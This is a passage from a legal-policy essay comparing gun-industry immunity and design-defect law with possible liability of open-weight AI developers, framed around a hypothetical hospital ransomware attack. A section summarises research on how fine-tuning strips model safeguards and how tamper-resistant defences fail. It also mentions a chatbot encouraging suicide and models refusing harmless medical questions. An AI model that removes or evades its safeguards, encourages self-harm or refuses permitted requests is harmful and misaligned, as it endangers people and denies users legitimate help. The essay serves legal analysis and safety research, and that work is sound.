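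The negligent entrustment exception helps victims who can point to a specific negligent sale. Everytown Law's *Firearms Litigation* (2026), a guide for plaintiffs' lawyers, describes a Missouri mother who phoned a gun shop in June 2012 to beg the manager not to sell a gun to her severely mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter a gun, and she promptly killed her father with it. Missouri's highest court let the mother sue for negligent entrustment. But the exception covers only sellers, and a manufacturer that ships to a wholesaler rarely knows anything about the eventual buyer.

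### Which laws count under the predicate exception

The predicate exception has produced the most important disputes because it can reach a manufacturer's own sales practices. It is named for the underlying, or predicate, violation that the plaintiff must show. The exception does not create a claim, so the plaintiff needs one that the law already recognises, such as negligence, and must also show that the violation was knowing and that it caused the harm.

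Congress gave two examples. In the first, a company falsifies or omits required records, or helps someone lie about a fact that affects whether a sale is lawful. For instance, a dealer might knowingly accept a straw purchaser's false form. In the second, a company helps sell a gun when it knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, that federal law bars the real buyer from having one.

Both examples concern laws about gun sales. But states also have broad statutes against public nuisance and unfair trade, and a plaintiff can argue that a careless gun company violates those too. If such statutes count as "applicable" to gun sales, many of the suits Congress wanted to stop could go ahead.

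New York City relied on a criminal nuisance statute, which forbids knowingly or recklessly endangering a considerable number of people through unlawful or unreasonable conduct. No court had applied it to gun suppliers for anything like the conduct in the city's suit. The companies moved to dismiss the case on the day PLCAA became law, but the trial judge, Jack Weinstein, refused because he thought the statute plainly fit the words of the exception.

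In *City of New York v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp.* (2008), the Second Circuit reversed the trial judge. It accepted that "applicable" can mean "capable of being applied", and that the nuisance law could be applied to gun sales, but thought this reading would let the exception "swallow the statute". It relied on the exception's two examples and on the congressional debates, in which Senator Craig had named the city's suit as one the bill would eliminate. The court concluded that a statute qualifies for the exception if it expressly regulates firearms, if courts have applied it to the sale and marketing of firearms, or if it clearly implicates their purchase and sale. It held that the nuisance law met none of these tests.

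The victims in *Ileto* argued instead that the companies had violated statutes, because California, unlike many states, has its general rules on negligence and nuisance in a statute, the state's civil code. The companies answered that only a statute exclusively about guns would count. The Ninth Circuit thought that the victims' reading was too broad and the companies' too narrow. It compared the victims' reading to reciting the laws of gravity, which do apply to every shot, when someone asks for the rules applicable to basketball. The companies' reading was too narrow because some of the laws in the Act's own examples are not exclusively about guns.

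The court then looked at the Act's purpose and history and ruled against the victims. If it had accepted their argument, the same claim could have survived in California and failed in most other states merely because California has codified its tort law.

Some courts have read the exception more broadly. Indiana's appeals court let the city of Gary's suit continue in 2007 despite PLCAA. In *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), a suit over the marketing of the rifle used in the Sandy Hook school shooting, Connecticut's highest court ruled that a general statute against unfair trade practices qualified. Even under the Second Circuit's narrower test, a general statute can qualify once courts have applied it to gun sales. The same kind of statute may therefore qualify in one state and not in another, depending on what each state's courts have already decided.

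### States write laws to fit the exception

Under the Second Circuit's test, a statute that expressly regulates firearms qualifies for the predicate exception. A state that wanted to revive nuisance suits could therefore pass one. The business law firm Foley & Lardner calls the combination of nuisance statutes and the predicate exception a "potential loophole" in PLCAA.

New York enacted an industry responsibility law in July 2021. It forbids gun companies to make, import, sell or market guns in a way that is unlawful or "unreasonable under all the circumstances" if in doing so they knowingly or recklessly contribute to a condition that endangers the public. The legislature took much of this wording from the criminal nuisance statute that New York City had relied on without success.

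The law also requires companies to use "reasonable controls and procedures" to prevent people from unlawfully possessing, using, marketing or selling their products in the state. The legislature's examples include security measures against theft and screening to stop sales to straw purchasers, traffickers and people at risk of injuring themselves or others. Boies Schiller Flexner's *The Supreme Court's Cert Denial in NSSF v. James Paves the Way* explains that the state attorney general, local governments' lawyers and certain injured people can all sue.

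This changed the position of someone like Stephen Fox, the wounded plaintiff in *Hamilton*. Twenty years after New York's highest court ruled against him, the legislature created a duty to take some of the precautions he had asked for.

About ten other states have followed, among them New Jersey, California and Illinois. The day after the Second Circuit upheld the New York law, the City of Chicago's *Motion for Leave to File Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) cited the ruling to the judge hearing its suit against Glock and described the Illinois law as similar.

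The National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the industry's trade association, and 14 companies challenged New York's law in December 2021, before the state had enforced it against anyone. The Second Circuit's decision in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2025) depended partly on what Congress had intended in 2005. The industry argued that Congress wanted to end liability for what strangers do with guns, so states could not restore it by statute. In New York's view, Congress wanted to stop judges and juries from inventing liability, and legislatures were still free to create it.

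The judges found support for both views in PLCAA. They decided that neither its text nor its history clearly showed that Congress meant to restrict state legislatures, and that a law addressed to gun companies obviously regulates firearms. The industry argued that a qualifying law must impose concrete requirements, as record-keeping rules do, because allowing a general duty to be reasonable would leave PLCAA with almost no effect. The judges answered that Congress had introduced its two examples of qualifying laws with the word "including", so other kinds of law could qualify.

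The industry's other argument was harder to dismiss. PLCAA's exception requires a knowing violation that proximately caused the harm, whereas New York's law also covers reckless conduct and does not expressly require proximate cause. But the companies were challenging the whole law before anyone had used it, so they had to show that it had no valid application. The judges needed only one counterexample, and they described a maker that knowingly failed to run background checks and unlawfully sold a gun to a man who then shot someone. A suit over that shooting would satisfy both New York's law and the federal exception.

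Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed with the result but disliked New York's law. He called it an attempt to "end-run PLCAA" and quoted Governor Andrew Cuomo, who said when he signed it that it would "right the wrong" done by the federal statute. If Jacobs had been free to decide, he would have limited the exception to laws closely resembling Congress's two examples, with rules clear enough for a company to be confident it was complying. He also expected judges to dismiss suits under the New York law that lacked proof of knowledge or proximate cause. Recklessness would be enough only if a court found that it amounted to knowledge.

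The ruling therefore keeps New York's law in force but does not establish how much a plaintiff can do with it. A victim suing under the law still has to satisfy the federal exception.

The industry asked the Supreme Court to review the decision in February 2026, and Montana, other states and 77 members of Congress supported the request. The New York Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) argued that PLCAA expressly permits suits over knowing violations of state laws on the sale and marketing of guns. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 15 June (docket for *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James*, 2026). This left the Second Circuit's ruling in place without endorsing it, and other federal appeals courts may still disagree.

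The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, may soon have to decide the question. New Jersey passed a similar law in 2022, and the NSSF challenged it almost immediately. The court threw out that challenge in 2023 because the state had not yet sued anyone. New Jersey has since sued two Pennsylvania sellers of ghost-gun kits, a shop that allegedly failed to secure guns that thieves later stole, and Glock (Janoski 2026, *Appeals court revives suit over NJ firearms law*).

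When the NSSF tried again, a trial judge ruled that it was entitled to sue but declined to consider its arguments, because federal courts generally stay out of cases under way in state courts. The Third Circuit reversed that decision on 8 September 2026, saying that New Jersey's position would create a "Catch-22" in which the association would always be suing too early or too late. It sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether PLCAA overrides the law.

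Turley (2026), in *Lock and [Re-]Loaded*, argues that PLCAA plainly overrides New Jersey's law. Turley, a law professor, relies partly on the Supreme Court's unanimous 2025 ruling against Mexico, which had accused American gun makers of helping traffickers. The court required Mexico to show that the makers took part in the crime and wanted it to succeed. That standard is a doubtful fit for New Jersey's law, because Mexico said the makers had helped other people break the law, whereas New Jersey says the companies broke the law themselves by failing to maintain reasonable controls.

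The suit against Glock tests how far that distinction goes. New Jersey alleges that Glock sells pistols that criminals can easily convert to automatic fire with an illegal device. The Shooting Wire's *Third Circuit Allows NSSF Challenge to N.J.'s 'Reasonable Controls' Law* (2026) reports the NSSF's response that New Jersey had promised the appeals court it would sue companies only over their own misconduct. The NSSF blames the criminals for the conversions, while New Jersey considers selling an easily converted pistol to be Glock's own misconduct. The patient's family and a developer would have the same argument about publishing a model whose safeguards a stranger can easily remove.

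### Immunity and AI developers

Gun companies usually raise PLCAA in a motion to dismiss, long before a case could reach a jury. Everytown Law tells plaintiffs' lawyers to expect this in most cases, and says that the Act has discouraged people from suing at all. Everytown Law campaigns against the industry, and nobody can count the suits that people never filed. It is easier to see how early dismissal limits the evidence that comes out. The *Hamilton* plaintiffs lost, but their four-week trial produced evidence about how makers supplied dealers. In *Ileto*, the trial judge halted the exchange of evidence once PLCAA became law, and the claims against Glock ended without a trial.

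Plaintiffs have focused on claims that PLCAA allows, and many of the successful ones concern a dealer and a particular sale. In 2015, two police officers won a verdict against a Wisconsin shop that had sold a gun to an obvious straw purchaser, and the case settled for $1 million. In January 2026, a jury returned a $10.5 million verdict against Walmart, which had sold a gun to an employee despite what the plaintiff described as obvious signs of mental illness and intoxication. Broad claims about how manufacturers distribute guns now usually depend on a statute like New York's. Many states also have immunity laws, so a plaintiff who satisfies PLCAA may still lose under state law, as the city of Gary did in Indiana.

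The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA) binds judges in every state, but no such statute covers AI developers. If the patient's family sued over the attack on the hospital, the developer would have to rely on ordinary tort law, and judges in different states have already disagreed about whether gun makers owed a duty.

For the same reason, gun makers' victories under PLCAA are poor evidence of how a lawsuit against a model developer would turn out. A judge who dismisses a case under the Act has usually not decided whether the company owed anyone a duty or took reasonable care. Decisions from before 2005, and decisions on questions that PLCAA leaves to state law, are better evidence.

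If Congress copied PLCAA for open weights, the family would almost certainly lose. The attack was a crime, so the bar would apply. The family has no contract with the developer, and it has no claim for negligent entrustment because the developer published the weights to everyone. A rule that treated the crime as the sole proximate cause would defeat a claim that the model was defective. That would leave the predicate exception, and the family would have to show that the developer had knowingly violated a statute governing the release of models. Without such a violation, the developer would be immune even if it had published the weights after its own tests showed that the model could disable a hospital.

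When Congress passed PLCAA in 2005, it could at least point to other laws that already governed the gun trade, and a company that knowingly broke them could still be sued. According to Ramakrishnan, little regulation applies before a model's release, so developers could not make the same argument. An immunity copied from PLCAA would remove most of the pressure that tort law puts on developers and replace it with very little.

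State legislatures could also move in the other direction and write an industry responsibility law for developers. Because developers have no federal immunity, such a law would not have to fit an exception, and it could create the duty that New York's judges would probably refuse to create. Most of the controls that New York's law lists for gun companies concern who gets the product and how securely a business stores it. Such controls are of little use once anyone can download the weights, so a law for developers would have to regulate what they do before the upload. If it required reasonable controls to prevent unlawful use, as New York's does, courts might have to decide whether publishing the weights of a very capable model could ever comply.

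## Design defect claims against guns and against open models

A judge might reject a negligence claim by the patient's family because the developer had no duty to control a ransomware gang. A design defect claim avoids some of that difficulty because it is about the product. The family would argue that the developer built a model whose safeguards a stranger could easily remove, and that it could have built a safer one.

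### Two tests for a defect

Courts mostly use one of two tests for a defective design, and some states use both. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. A stepladder that buckles under a person of average weight fails this test, and the injured person does not have to explain how to build a better one. A sharp kitchen knife passes because ordinary consumers expect it to cut.

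Under the risk-utility test, jurors weigh a design's benefits against its dangers, given the alternatives. California's model jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, tells them to consider how serious and how likely the potential harm was, whether a safer design was feasible when the company made the product, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been. This is close to the negligence formula, except that the jury judges a design instead of someone's conduct.

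States divide the burden of proof differently. In California, the plaintiff must show that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the 1998 successor to the summary quoted earlier, the plaintiff must normally identify a reasonable alternative design. The family would much prefer California's rule, because the developer knows far more than they do about how else it could have trained the model.

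Most courts let injured bystanders sue over a defect, so it would not matter that the patient never used the model. But the consumer-expectations test would not help the family much, because people who download open weights expect to be able to alter them, and the gang got the product it expected. The family would have a stronger claim under the risk-utility test.

### Guns that worked as designed

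In the early 1980s, plaintiffs began to argue that small handguns were defective even when they worked perfectly, because they did the public more harm than good. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Texas and Mississippi, rejected this argument under Louisiana law in *Perkins v. F.I.E. Corp.* (1985). One plaintiff was the mother of Kathy Newman, a medical student who had been kidnapped and murdered. The judges held that the pistols were not defective, because they had fired when someone pulled the trigger and every buyer knows that a handgun can kill. They refused to weigh the social harms and benefits of handguns when nothing was wrong with the pistols themselves. They also refused to treat selling handguns as an abnormally dangerous activity, because the danger came from what buyers did after the sale.

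The Second Circuit applied similar reasoning to ammunition in *McCarthy v. Olin Corp.* (1997). A gunman had shot passengers on a Long Island commuter train with bullets designed to expand on impact and cause worse wounds. The majority held that the bullets were not defective because they were meant to expand, so it did not weigh their risks against their usefulness. Judge Guido Calabresi dissented and would have asked New York's highest court to decide.

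Most other courts agreed with *Perkins*. Eggen and Culhane report that strict liability suits against gun makers failed "with rare exceptions". The drafters of the Restatement (Third) also declined to extend strict products liability to guns that had not malfunctioned. Eggen and Culhane proposed that courts instead ask whether a type of gun has a "manifestly unreasonable" design. The Restatement recognises this idea, but Eggen and Culhane thought its definition was too narrow. Their version adapts the factors that courts use for abnormally dangerous activities and applies them to a maker's design and marketing decisions. They applied it to several types of gun to show that some would fail the test and others would pass.

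Maryland's highest court had already tried something similar in *Kelley v. R.G. Industries* (1985). A robber had shot Olen Kelley, a grocery store worker, with a cheap short-barrelled revolver in 1981. The court rejected the ordinary defect claim for much the same reasons as the Fifth Circuit, but created a new form of strict liability for "Saturday night specials", small, badly made handguns that it thought were of little use for sport, police work or self-defence but attractive to criminals. A company that made or sold one would have to compensate an innocent person whom a criminal shot with it, even if the gun worked properly.

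A 1988 Maryland law abolished this liability and instead set up a board to decide which handguns dealers could sell. Opponents forced a referendum, and voters kept the law. California had gone further in 1983 by forbidding courts to find a gun defective because its dangers outweighed its benefits, but it repealed that statute in 2002.

If the family argued that the model was simply too dangerous to publish, they would be making the argument that failed in *Perkins*. The model did what the gang asked, and the skills that help an intruder find a weakness in a hospital's network also help the hospital's staff find and fix it. A court could follow *Kelley* and single out models with little legitimate use, such as one trained only to write ransomware. But the model in the hospital example is useful to many lawful users, whereas the Maryland judges thought Saturday night specials were not.

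### A missing safety device

Plaintiffs did better when they accepted that a gun was a lawful product and argued that it should have had a particular safety device. In *Smith v. Bryco Arms* (2001), a teenager had shot his friend Sean Smith with a pistol he thought was unloaded because he had seen that the magazine was out. A cartridge was still in the chamber. Smith's family argued that the pistol should have had a device that stops it firing without its magazine, or an indicator showing that the chamber was loaded. Other manufacturers had used such devices for decades. The trial judge ruled for the maker without a trial, but New Mexico's appeals court reversed, holding that ordinary products liability law applies to guns and that a jury could decide whether the design was defective.

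For this claim, the jury could compare the pistol with a nearly identical one that had an extra part, without having to decide whether America should have small pistols. The danger was also less obvious than the one in *Perkins*, since many people do not realise that a gun can fire with its magazine out.

Everytown Law describes a similar case in California. Enrique Chavez, a Los Angeles police officer, left his Glock under his car seat, and his three-year-old son fired it through the back of the seat and paralysed him. Chavez argued that a manual safety, a grip safety or a heavier trigger would have prevented this. The trial judge ruled for Glock, an appeals court reversed, and the parties settled. Other plaintiffs say that Sig Sauer's P320 pistol fires when nobody has pulled the trigger. Firing that way is a malfunction in the ordinary sense, and even the judges in *Perkins* would have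 recognised it as a possible defect.

PLCAA has made these cases harder to win when the shooting was a crime. In *Adames v. Sheahan* (2009), the Illinois Supreme Court considered an accident much like the one in *Bryco*. Thirteen-year-old Billy Swan found his father's service pistol, took out the magazine, and, believing the gun could not fire, shot and killed his friend Josh Adames. Josh's parents argued that Beretta should have fitted a device that prevents the pistol from firing without its magazine.

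The court held that PLCAA barred the suit. A juvenile court had found that Billy committed involuntary manslaughter and reckless discharge of a firearm, so the death resulted from criminal misuse. The parents relied on PLCAA's exception for defective designs, which does not apply when a "volitional act that constituted a criminal offense" caused the gun to fire. They argued that Billy had not meant to fire a bullet, but the court found it enough that he had meant to pull the trigger. His act was therefore the sole legal cause of the death, whether or not a cheap device would have saved Josh. A three-year-old like Chavez's son cannot commit a crime, so the same rule would not have defeated Chavez's case.

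No such rule protects AI developers, so *Bryco* is a better guide than *Adames* to how a court would treat the family's claim. But a magazine device only has to protect people from a mistake. The ransomware gang removed the model's safeguards on purpose, so the family would need a safeguard that could withstand deliberate attempts to defeat it.

### Pistols that convert to automatic fire

The suits against Glock come closest to this problem. A Glock pistol fires one shot for each pull of the trigger unless someone has fitted a "switch", a small device that makes the pistol fire continuously. Federal law treats the switch itself as a machine gun, so having one is usually a crime.

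New Jersey's allegations appear in the Superior Court of New Jersey's *Order Denying Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The state says that a switch costs less than $20, takes minutes to install and lets the pistol fire at up to 1,200 rounds a minute. In April 2023 someone fired 28 rounds in just over a second at a public housing complex in Newark, injuring three people. Chicago's police recovered more than 1,300 converted Glocks between 2021 and May 2024, according to *In Major Victory for Public Safety* (2025) by Everytown Law, which represents the city in its case.

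New Jersey alleges that Glock knew its design was unusually easy to convert to automatic fire and ignored repeated requests from officials to change it, even though it had shown in Europe that it could. The state does not claim that ordinary pistols are too dangerous to sell. ProPublica points out that other companies' pistols can be converted too, but Chicago's lawyers allege that Glock's design makes one type of switch particularly easy to install, which has made it popular with criminals.

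Glock argues that its pistols are safe when they leave the factory and become dangerous only when a criminal alters them. It says a defect must exist at the time of sale. New Jersey replies that a manufacturer must design for foreseeable misuse and alteration, even when the alteration is a crime.

PLCAA's exception for defective designs is of little use to these plaintiffs because most people who shoot someone with a converted Glock do it deliberately. The plaintiffs have therefore relied mainly on the predicate exception, which covers knowing violations of laws on the sale or marketing of guns. New Jersey even argues that knowingly violating the state's product liability statute qualifies, which would let a design defect claim proceed under the predicate exception.

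Minnesota brought seven claims, including one for products liability. In its *Order Denying Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025), Hennepin County District Court accepted that the state's consumer protection statutes are the kind of law the predicate exception covers. The court also held that PLCAA bars whole suits rather than individual claims, so if one claim fits an exception, PLCAA doesn't bar the others. Some courts disagree. A federal judge in Texas reasoned in 2023 that this approach would let plaintiffs bring claims that Congress meant to stop.

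Glock's Austrian parent company, which has no American firearms licence, conceded that PLCAA does not protect it. It asked for dismissal on other grounds, including that Minnesota law did not support the claims, but the judge refused. The case against the parent is more like a case against an AI developer, because the parent has only ordinary legal defences.

Judges in Minnesota, Illinois and New Jersey refused to dismiss these suits between August and October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Glock Inc. Must Face Chicago Lawsuit Over Pistol ‘Switches’* (2025) reported that the judge in the Chicago case found the city had adequately alleged deceptive and unfair practices. Glock (2025) then asked the judge to let it appeal immediately, arguing that PLCAA should spare it from having to present a defence at all. The City of Chicago responded in *Chicago Opposition to Glock 308 Motion to Certify*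 (2025) that Minnesota's appeals court had already declined to hear an early appeal in that state's case.

Delaware's attorney general sued Glock in October 2026 (Reynolds (2026), *Jennings sues Glock gun manufacturer in first-of-its-kind automatic weapons case*). Minnesota's suit was still under way in mid-November. Detectives in Hennepin County had just seized nearly 1,000 switches, according to O'Neal (2026), *1,000 ‘Glock switch’ machine gun conversion devices seized in Hennepin Co*. No jury appears to have decided yet whether the pistols are defective.

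In October 2025, Glock announced that it would discontinue many of its models and introduce a "V" series, which the gun press described as a redesign to block existing switches. Glock said it was simplifying its range. California had just passed a law banning dealers from selling easily convertible pistols from July 2026. In most American courts, a plaintiff cannot use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective, but can use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the company denies this. Feasibility is an important part of the plaintiffs' case, so the redesign could help them if Glock disputes it.

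Connecticut and Maryland have also passed bans. Glock sued over Connecticut's, arguing that the law should not cover the company's pistols and is unconstitutionally vague if it does (Law360, *Glock Says Conn. Ban On 'Convertible Pistols' Is Too Vague*). A federal judge temporarily blocked the law in October 2026 (Dwyer, 2026, *Judge pauses CT ban on sale of 'convertible pistols'*). Glock sued over Maryland's ban the following month (Knighton, 2026, *Glock Sues Maryland Over Gun Ban*).

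A developer whose model a stranger has altered could borrow Glock's argument that its product was safe when it left the company's hands, but the argument is weaker for the developer. A switch gives a pistol a new ability, whereas removing a model's safeguards mostly exposes abilities the model already had when the developer published it. Fitting a switch is also a crime in itself, while altering an open model is usually lawful, and allowing people to do so is one of the main reasons for publishing weights.

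The developer has a better argument about alternative designs. If Glock can block switches without affecting how the pistol works for lawful owners, those owners lose almost nothing with the safer design. Nobody has found a comparable change to open weights that prevents harmful modifications while still allowing useful ones.

### Models as products

Before a jury could apply either defect test to a model, a court would have to decide that the model is a product. Products liability developed around physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to choose which to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, although it suggested that software might be.

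Whether software counts as a product is still unsettled, but several recent decisions favour plaintiffs. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeals court that treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in 2025, and a federal judge in California who did the same for some design features of social media platforms in 2023. A California state judge disagreed about social media in 2023 but let negligence claims continue.

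The leading AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters. A federal judge in Florida held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. The judge also let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied the underlying model technology as a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and judges elsewhere do not have to follow it.

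The *Garcia* distinction could matter to the patient's family. If the gang had only asked the model for advice and carried out the attack itself, the developer would argue the model was more like the mushroom encyclopedia. If the model had searched the hospital's network and written and run the malicious code, it would be easier to see the model as a tool with a design flaw.

The family would also have to show that the developer sold the model or otherwise distributed it commercially. Weights are usually free to download, but courts can treat a free product as commercial if a company gives it away to promote something else, as a shop does with free samples. Ramakrishnan thinks this arguably covers a developer that publishes weights for a commercial advantage, such as lowering the price of things people use alongside its products. For example, a chip company might publish a model to sell more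 chips for running it. A developer with no such motive has almost certainly not distributed its model commercially.

This would produce a strange result. If a university and a chip company published equally dangerous models, and either one led to a patient's death, the family might have a products liability claim only against the company. Courts could extend products liability to noncommercial releases, but Ramakrishnan points out that everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable for its defects, so a hobbyist who adapted a free model and put it online could be liable too. He would rather leave noncommercial releases to negligence law, which applies whether or not anyone made money, unless a judge finds that there was no duty of care.

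### Safer ways to train and release a model

If a court accepted that the model is a product, the family would then have to persuade the jury that the developer had a better design available.

Ramakrishnan doubts that the word "design" fits, because developers find a model's weights through an automated search rather than choosing them one by one. If a developer failed to test a model properly, asking jurors about an alternative design is an indirect way to ask how much testing it should have done. Jurors might focus too much on the finished model and too little on the decisions that led to its release. The family could address this by pointing to particular choices the developer made in training.

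One option is to filter dangerous information out of the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text about biological threats from the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training and did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities. The filtered models also withstood a much larger amount of hostile fine-tuning than models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool.

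These results would help a plaintiff whose relative had died in a biological attack. They would help the patient's family less, because breaking into a computer draws heavily on ordinary programming and security knowledge, and filtering all of that out would make a model much worse at programming.

Another option is to train the safeguards to resist removal. Tamirisa, Bharathi, Phan and colleagues reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that their method withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Qi, Wei, Carlini and colleagues retested that method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat both. They also warned that such defences are very difficult to evaluate, so developers can easily think a defence works when it does not.

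The need for such safeguards is probably growing. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen, Gleave and colleagues compared models with and without their safeguards and found that removing them increased dangerous capabilities more in larger models than in smaller ones. A family could use this finding to show that the risk was serious. The developer could use the failure of tamper-resistant training to argue that no safer open model was feasible.

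The family might say that in that case the developer should not have published the weights, and should have offered the model only through a service, where it could have watched for misuse. The safeguards on such services are imperfect, but the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that, for some kinds of harmful request, breaking the strongest safeguards took more time and more sophisticated attacks.

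A developer can also release a model in stages. Ramakrishnan describes how Anthropic first gave a powerful recent model to a limited group that included organisations responsible for critical infrastructure. This gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before wider release. A developer could do the same before publishing weights. The delay might have given the hospital time to fix the flaw that the gang used, but it would not make the published model safer.

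It is doubtful whether either of these is an alternative design, because the weights might be identical and the only difference would be who received them and when. A judge could treat the family's complaint as one about distribution and then ask whether the developer had a duty to protect strangers, the question on which gun victims lost in *Hamilton*. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about a developer that gives a dangerous model to an unsuitable tester. He sees this as a careless decision about access, which is better described as negligence than as a defect in the model.

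What each alternative would cost other people also matters. In the earlier invented example, publishing the model adds three percentage points to the chance of an attack that would do $200 million of harm, which adds $6 million in expected losses. The figures for the alternatives are also invented.

| | Filter the training data, then publish | Offer the model only through a service |
|---|---|---|
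| Added chance of an attack | 2 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Expected harm that it prevents | $2 million | $5 million |
| Cost to the developer and lost benefits to users | $1.5 million | $10 million |
| Could a jury find plain publication defective by comparison? | Yes | No |

The service prevents more harm, but it fails the comparison because it takes too much away from lawful users. The family would be better off proposing the smaller change. Similarly, the plaintiffs in *Bryco*, who asked for an extra part, were better off than the plaintiffs in *Perkins*, who asked a court to condemn small handguns. But the family would have to prove that the smaller change would have stopped this gang, and it might not have.

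Some developers now test for this problem before releasing a model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned one of the company's open models to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model was still less capable in these areas than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and it added little to what other open models could already do.

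Doing this would give a developer good evidence that its release was reasonable, at least for that model. Without it, the developer would find it harder to argue that nobody could have known what an altered version might do. But reassuring results from 2025 would be little evidence about a stronger model. In April 2026, in an interview that Ramakrishnan cites, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that Chinese open models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half.

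### Altered models

The developer would also argue that it was no longer responsible once the gang altered the model. Products liability normally requires a product to reach the injured person without a substantial change in its condition, and states differ on how to treat foreseeable changes.

New York's rule favours manufacturers. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine so that its workers could work faster, and a teenage worker injured his hand. The manufacturer knew about the practice, but New York's highest court still held that it was not liable, because it did not have to design a machine whose safety features could not be bypassed.

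New York courts later recognised an exception for products that a company has deliberately made usable without the safety feature. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), which involved a forklift with a removable guard over the driver's head, the court let the injured worker's claim go to trial.

New Jersey is more generous to plaintiffs. In *Soler v. Castmaster* (1984), a case about an altered metal-casting machine, the state's highest court held that a manufacturer can be liable if it should have foreseen the alteration and could feasibly have designed the machine to avoid the danger. New Jersey relies on this kind of rule against Glock.

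A developer of open weights would have trouble denying that the alteration was foreseeable. People stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama models, so any developer knows that somebody will probably do the same to its own. The family would have a good argument even in New York, because a developer publishes weights so that people can modify them, and so the safeguards resemble the forklift's removable guard more than the machine's safety gate.

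The developer's best answer is that adapting a model and removing its safeguards serve different purposes. The developer intended people to teach the model a new language or adapt it to medical records, and its licence may have forbidden them to remove the safeguards. It would also argue that the forklift's owner could have kept the guard on with no loss, while a developer cannot prevent harmful fine-tuning without giving up the useful kind. This last argument concerns whether a safer alternative existed, and a court might decide the case on that question without settling whether the alteration defeated the claim.

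Even if a court excused the alteration, it would still have to consider the attack. Unlike the worker in *Robinson*, who was injured in an accident, the patient died because of a deliberate crime. The family would need to convince the judge that this crime was one of the dangers that made the model's design unreasonable.

### The argument for strict liability

Because of these difficulties, some scholars propose making developers strictly liable, so that a victim would not have to prove carelessness or a defective design. Ramakrishnan summarises one of the main arguments of the law professor Gabriel Weil, a leading advocate. If a developer carelessly fails to test a model and the model injures someone, the victim has to prove that more testing would have prevented the injury, perhaps because the developer would have found the problem and held the model back. Nobody can easily trace how a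 model came to behave as it did, so the victim may lose even when the developer was careless.

Weil also thinks that strict liability would give developers better incentives. A court applying negligence can only consider precautions it knows of, and nobody yet knows how to make the most capable models reliably safe. A developer that has to pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require, or to delay release until it finds them.

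Ramakrishnan replies with the objection described earlier, that developers would pay all the costs of a technology whose benefits go largely to others, and would withhold useful abilities. For instance, a developer might make its model refuse harmless questions about safe doses of a common medicine.

An old answer to this objection comes from *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English case about a haystack set on fire by sparks from a traction engine. The judge said that if a machine could not earn enough to pay for the damage it did, it ought to be suppressed. Ramakrishnan thinks this assumes markets work better than they do. He notes that vaccine makers have probably left the market or produced too little because of liability costs, although vaccines do far more good than harm.

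Weil proposes that governments subsidise the kinds of AI development that benefit the public. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work, because a developer with a large general subsidy would still save money by making its model refuse any request that might lead to a lawsuit. A subsidy would have to reward particular abilities in particular circumstances, and he does not expect a legislature to pass such a scheme or know how to run it. This is a strong objection for open weights, because many different people use them for purposes the developer never hears about.

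A narrower proposal would limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan's case against this version is less conclusive. He asks where to draw the line between a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself, one that can find flaws in complex software and one that can find flaws in simple software. That is difficult, but legislatures draw similar lines when they regulate explosives and drugs, and a rule can be useful without a perfect definition.

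His stronger argument is that dangerous abilities may also have important uses. If attackers already have capable hacking models, publishing another one might help hospitals defend themselves more than it helps criminals attack them. Strict liability would ignore that benefit, whereas a jury in a negligence case could consider it. Courts would also struggle to call releasing such models abnormally dangerous once many developers were doing it, because the law usually reserves that category for uncommon activities.

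Ramakrishnan is open to a limited form of strict products liability for obvious malfunctions, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to commit suicide. He would also consider letting juries infer negligence from such malfunctions. Neither would help the patient's family, since the model did not malfunction when it followed the gang's instructions.

Strict liability would help plaintiffs by sparing them the arguments about alternative designs and altered copies. But a court would have to create it for a product with many lawful uses, which even the Maryland judges in *Kelley* declined to do for handguns in general. A legislature could adopt it, choose which model abilities the rule covers, and require insurance so that the developer could pay damages.

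## Claims based on how the product was marketed

Strict liability for dangerous abilities would probably need a new statute, but every state already has a consumer protection statute. These statutes let plaintiffs challenge what a company said about a product without proving that the product was defective. Gun victims have used them to argue that a maker's advertising encouraged the kind of attack that injured them.

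### The office tower shooting in San Francisco

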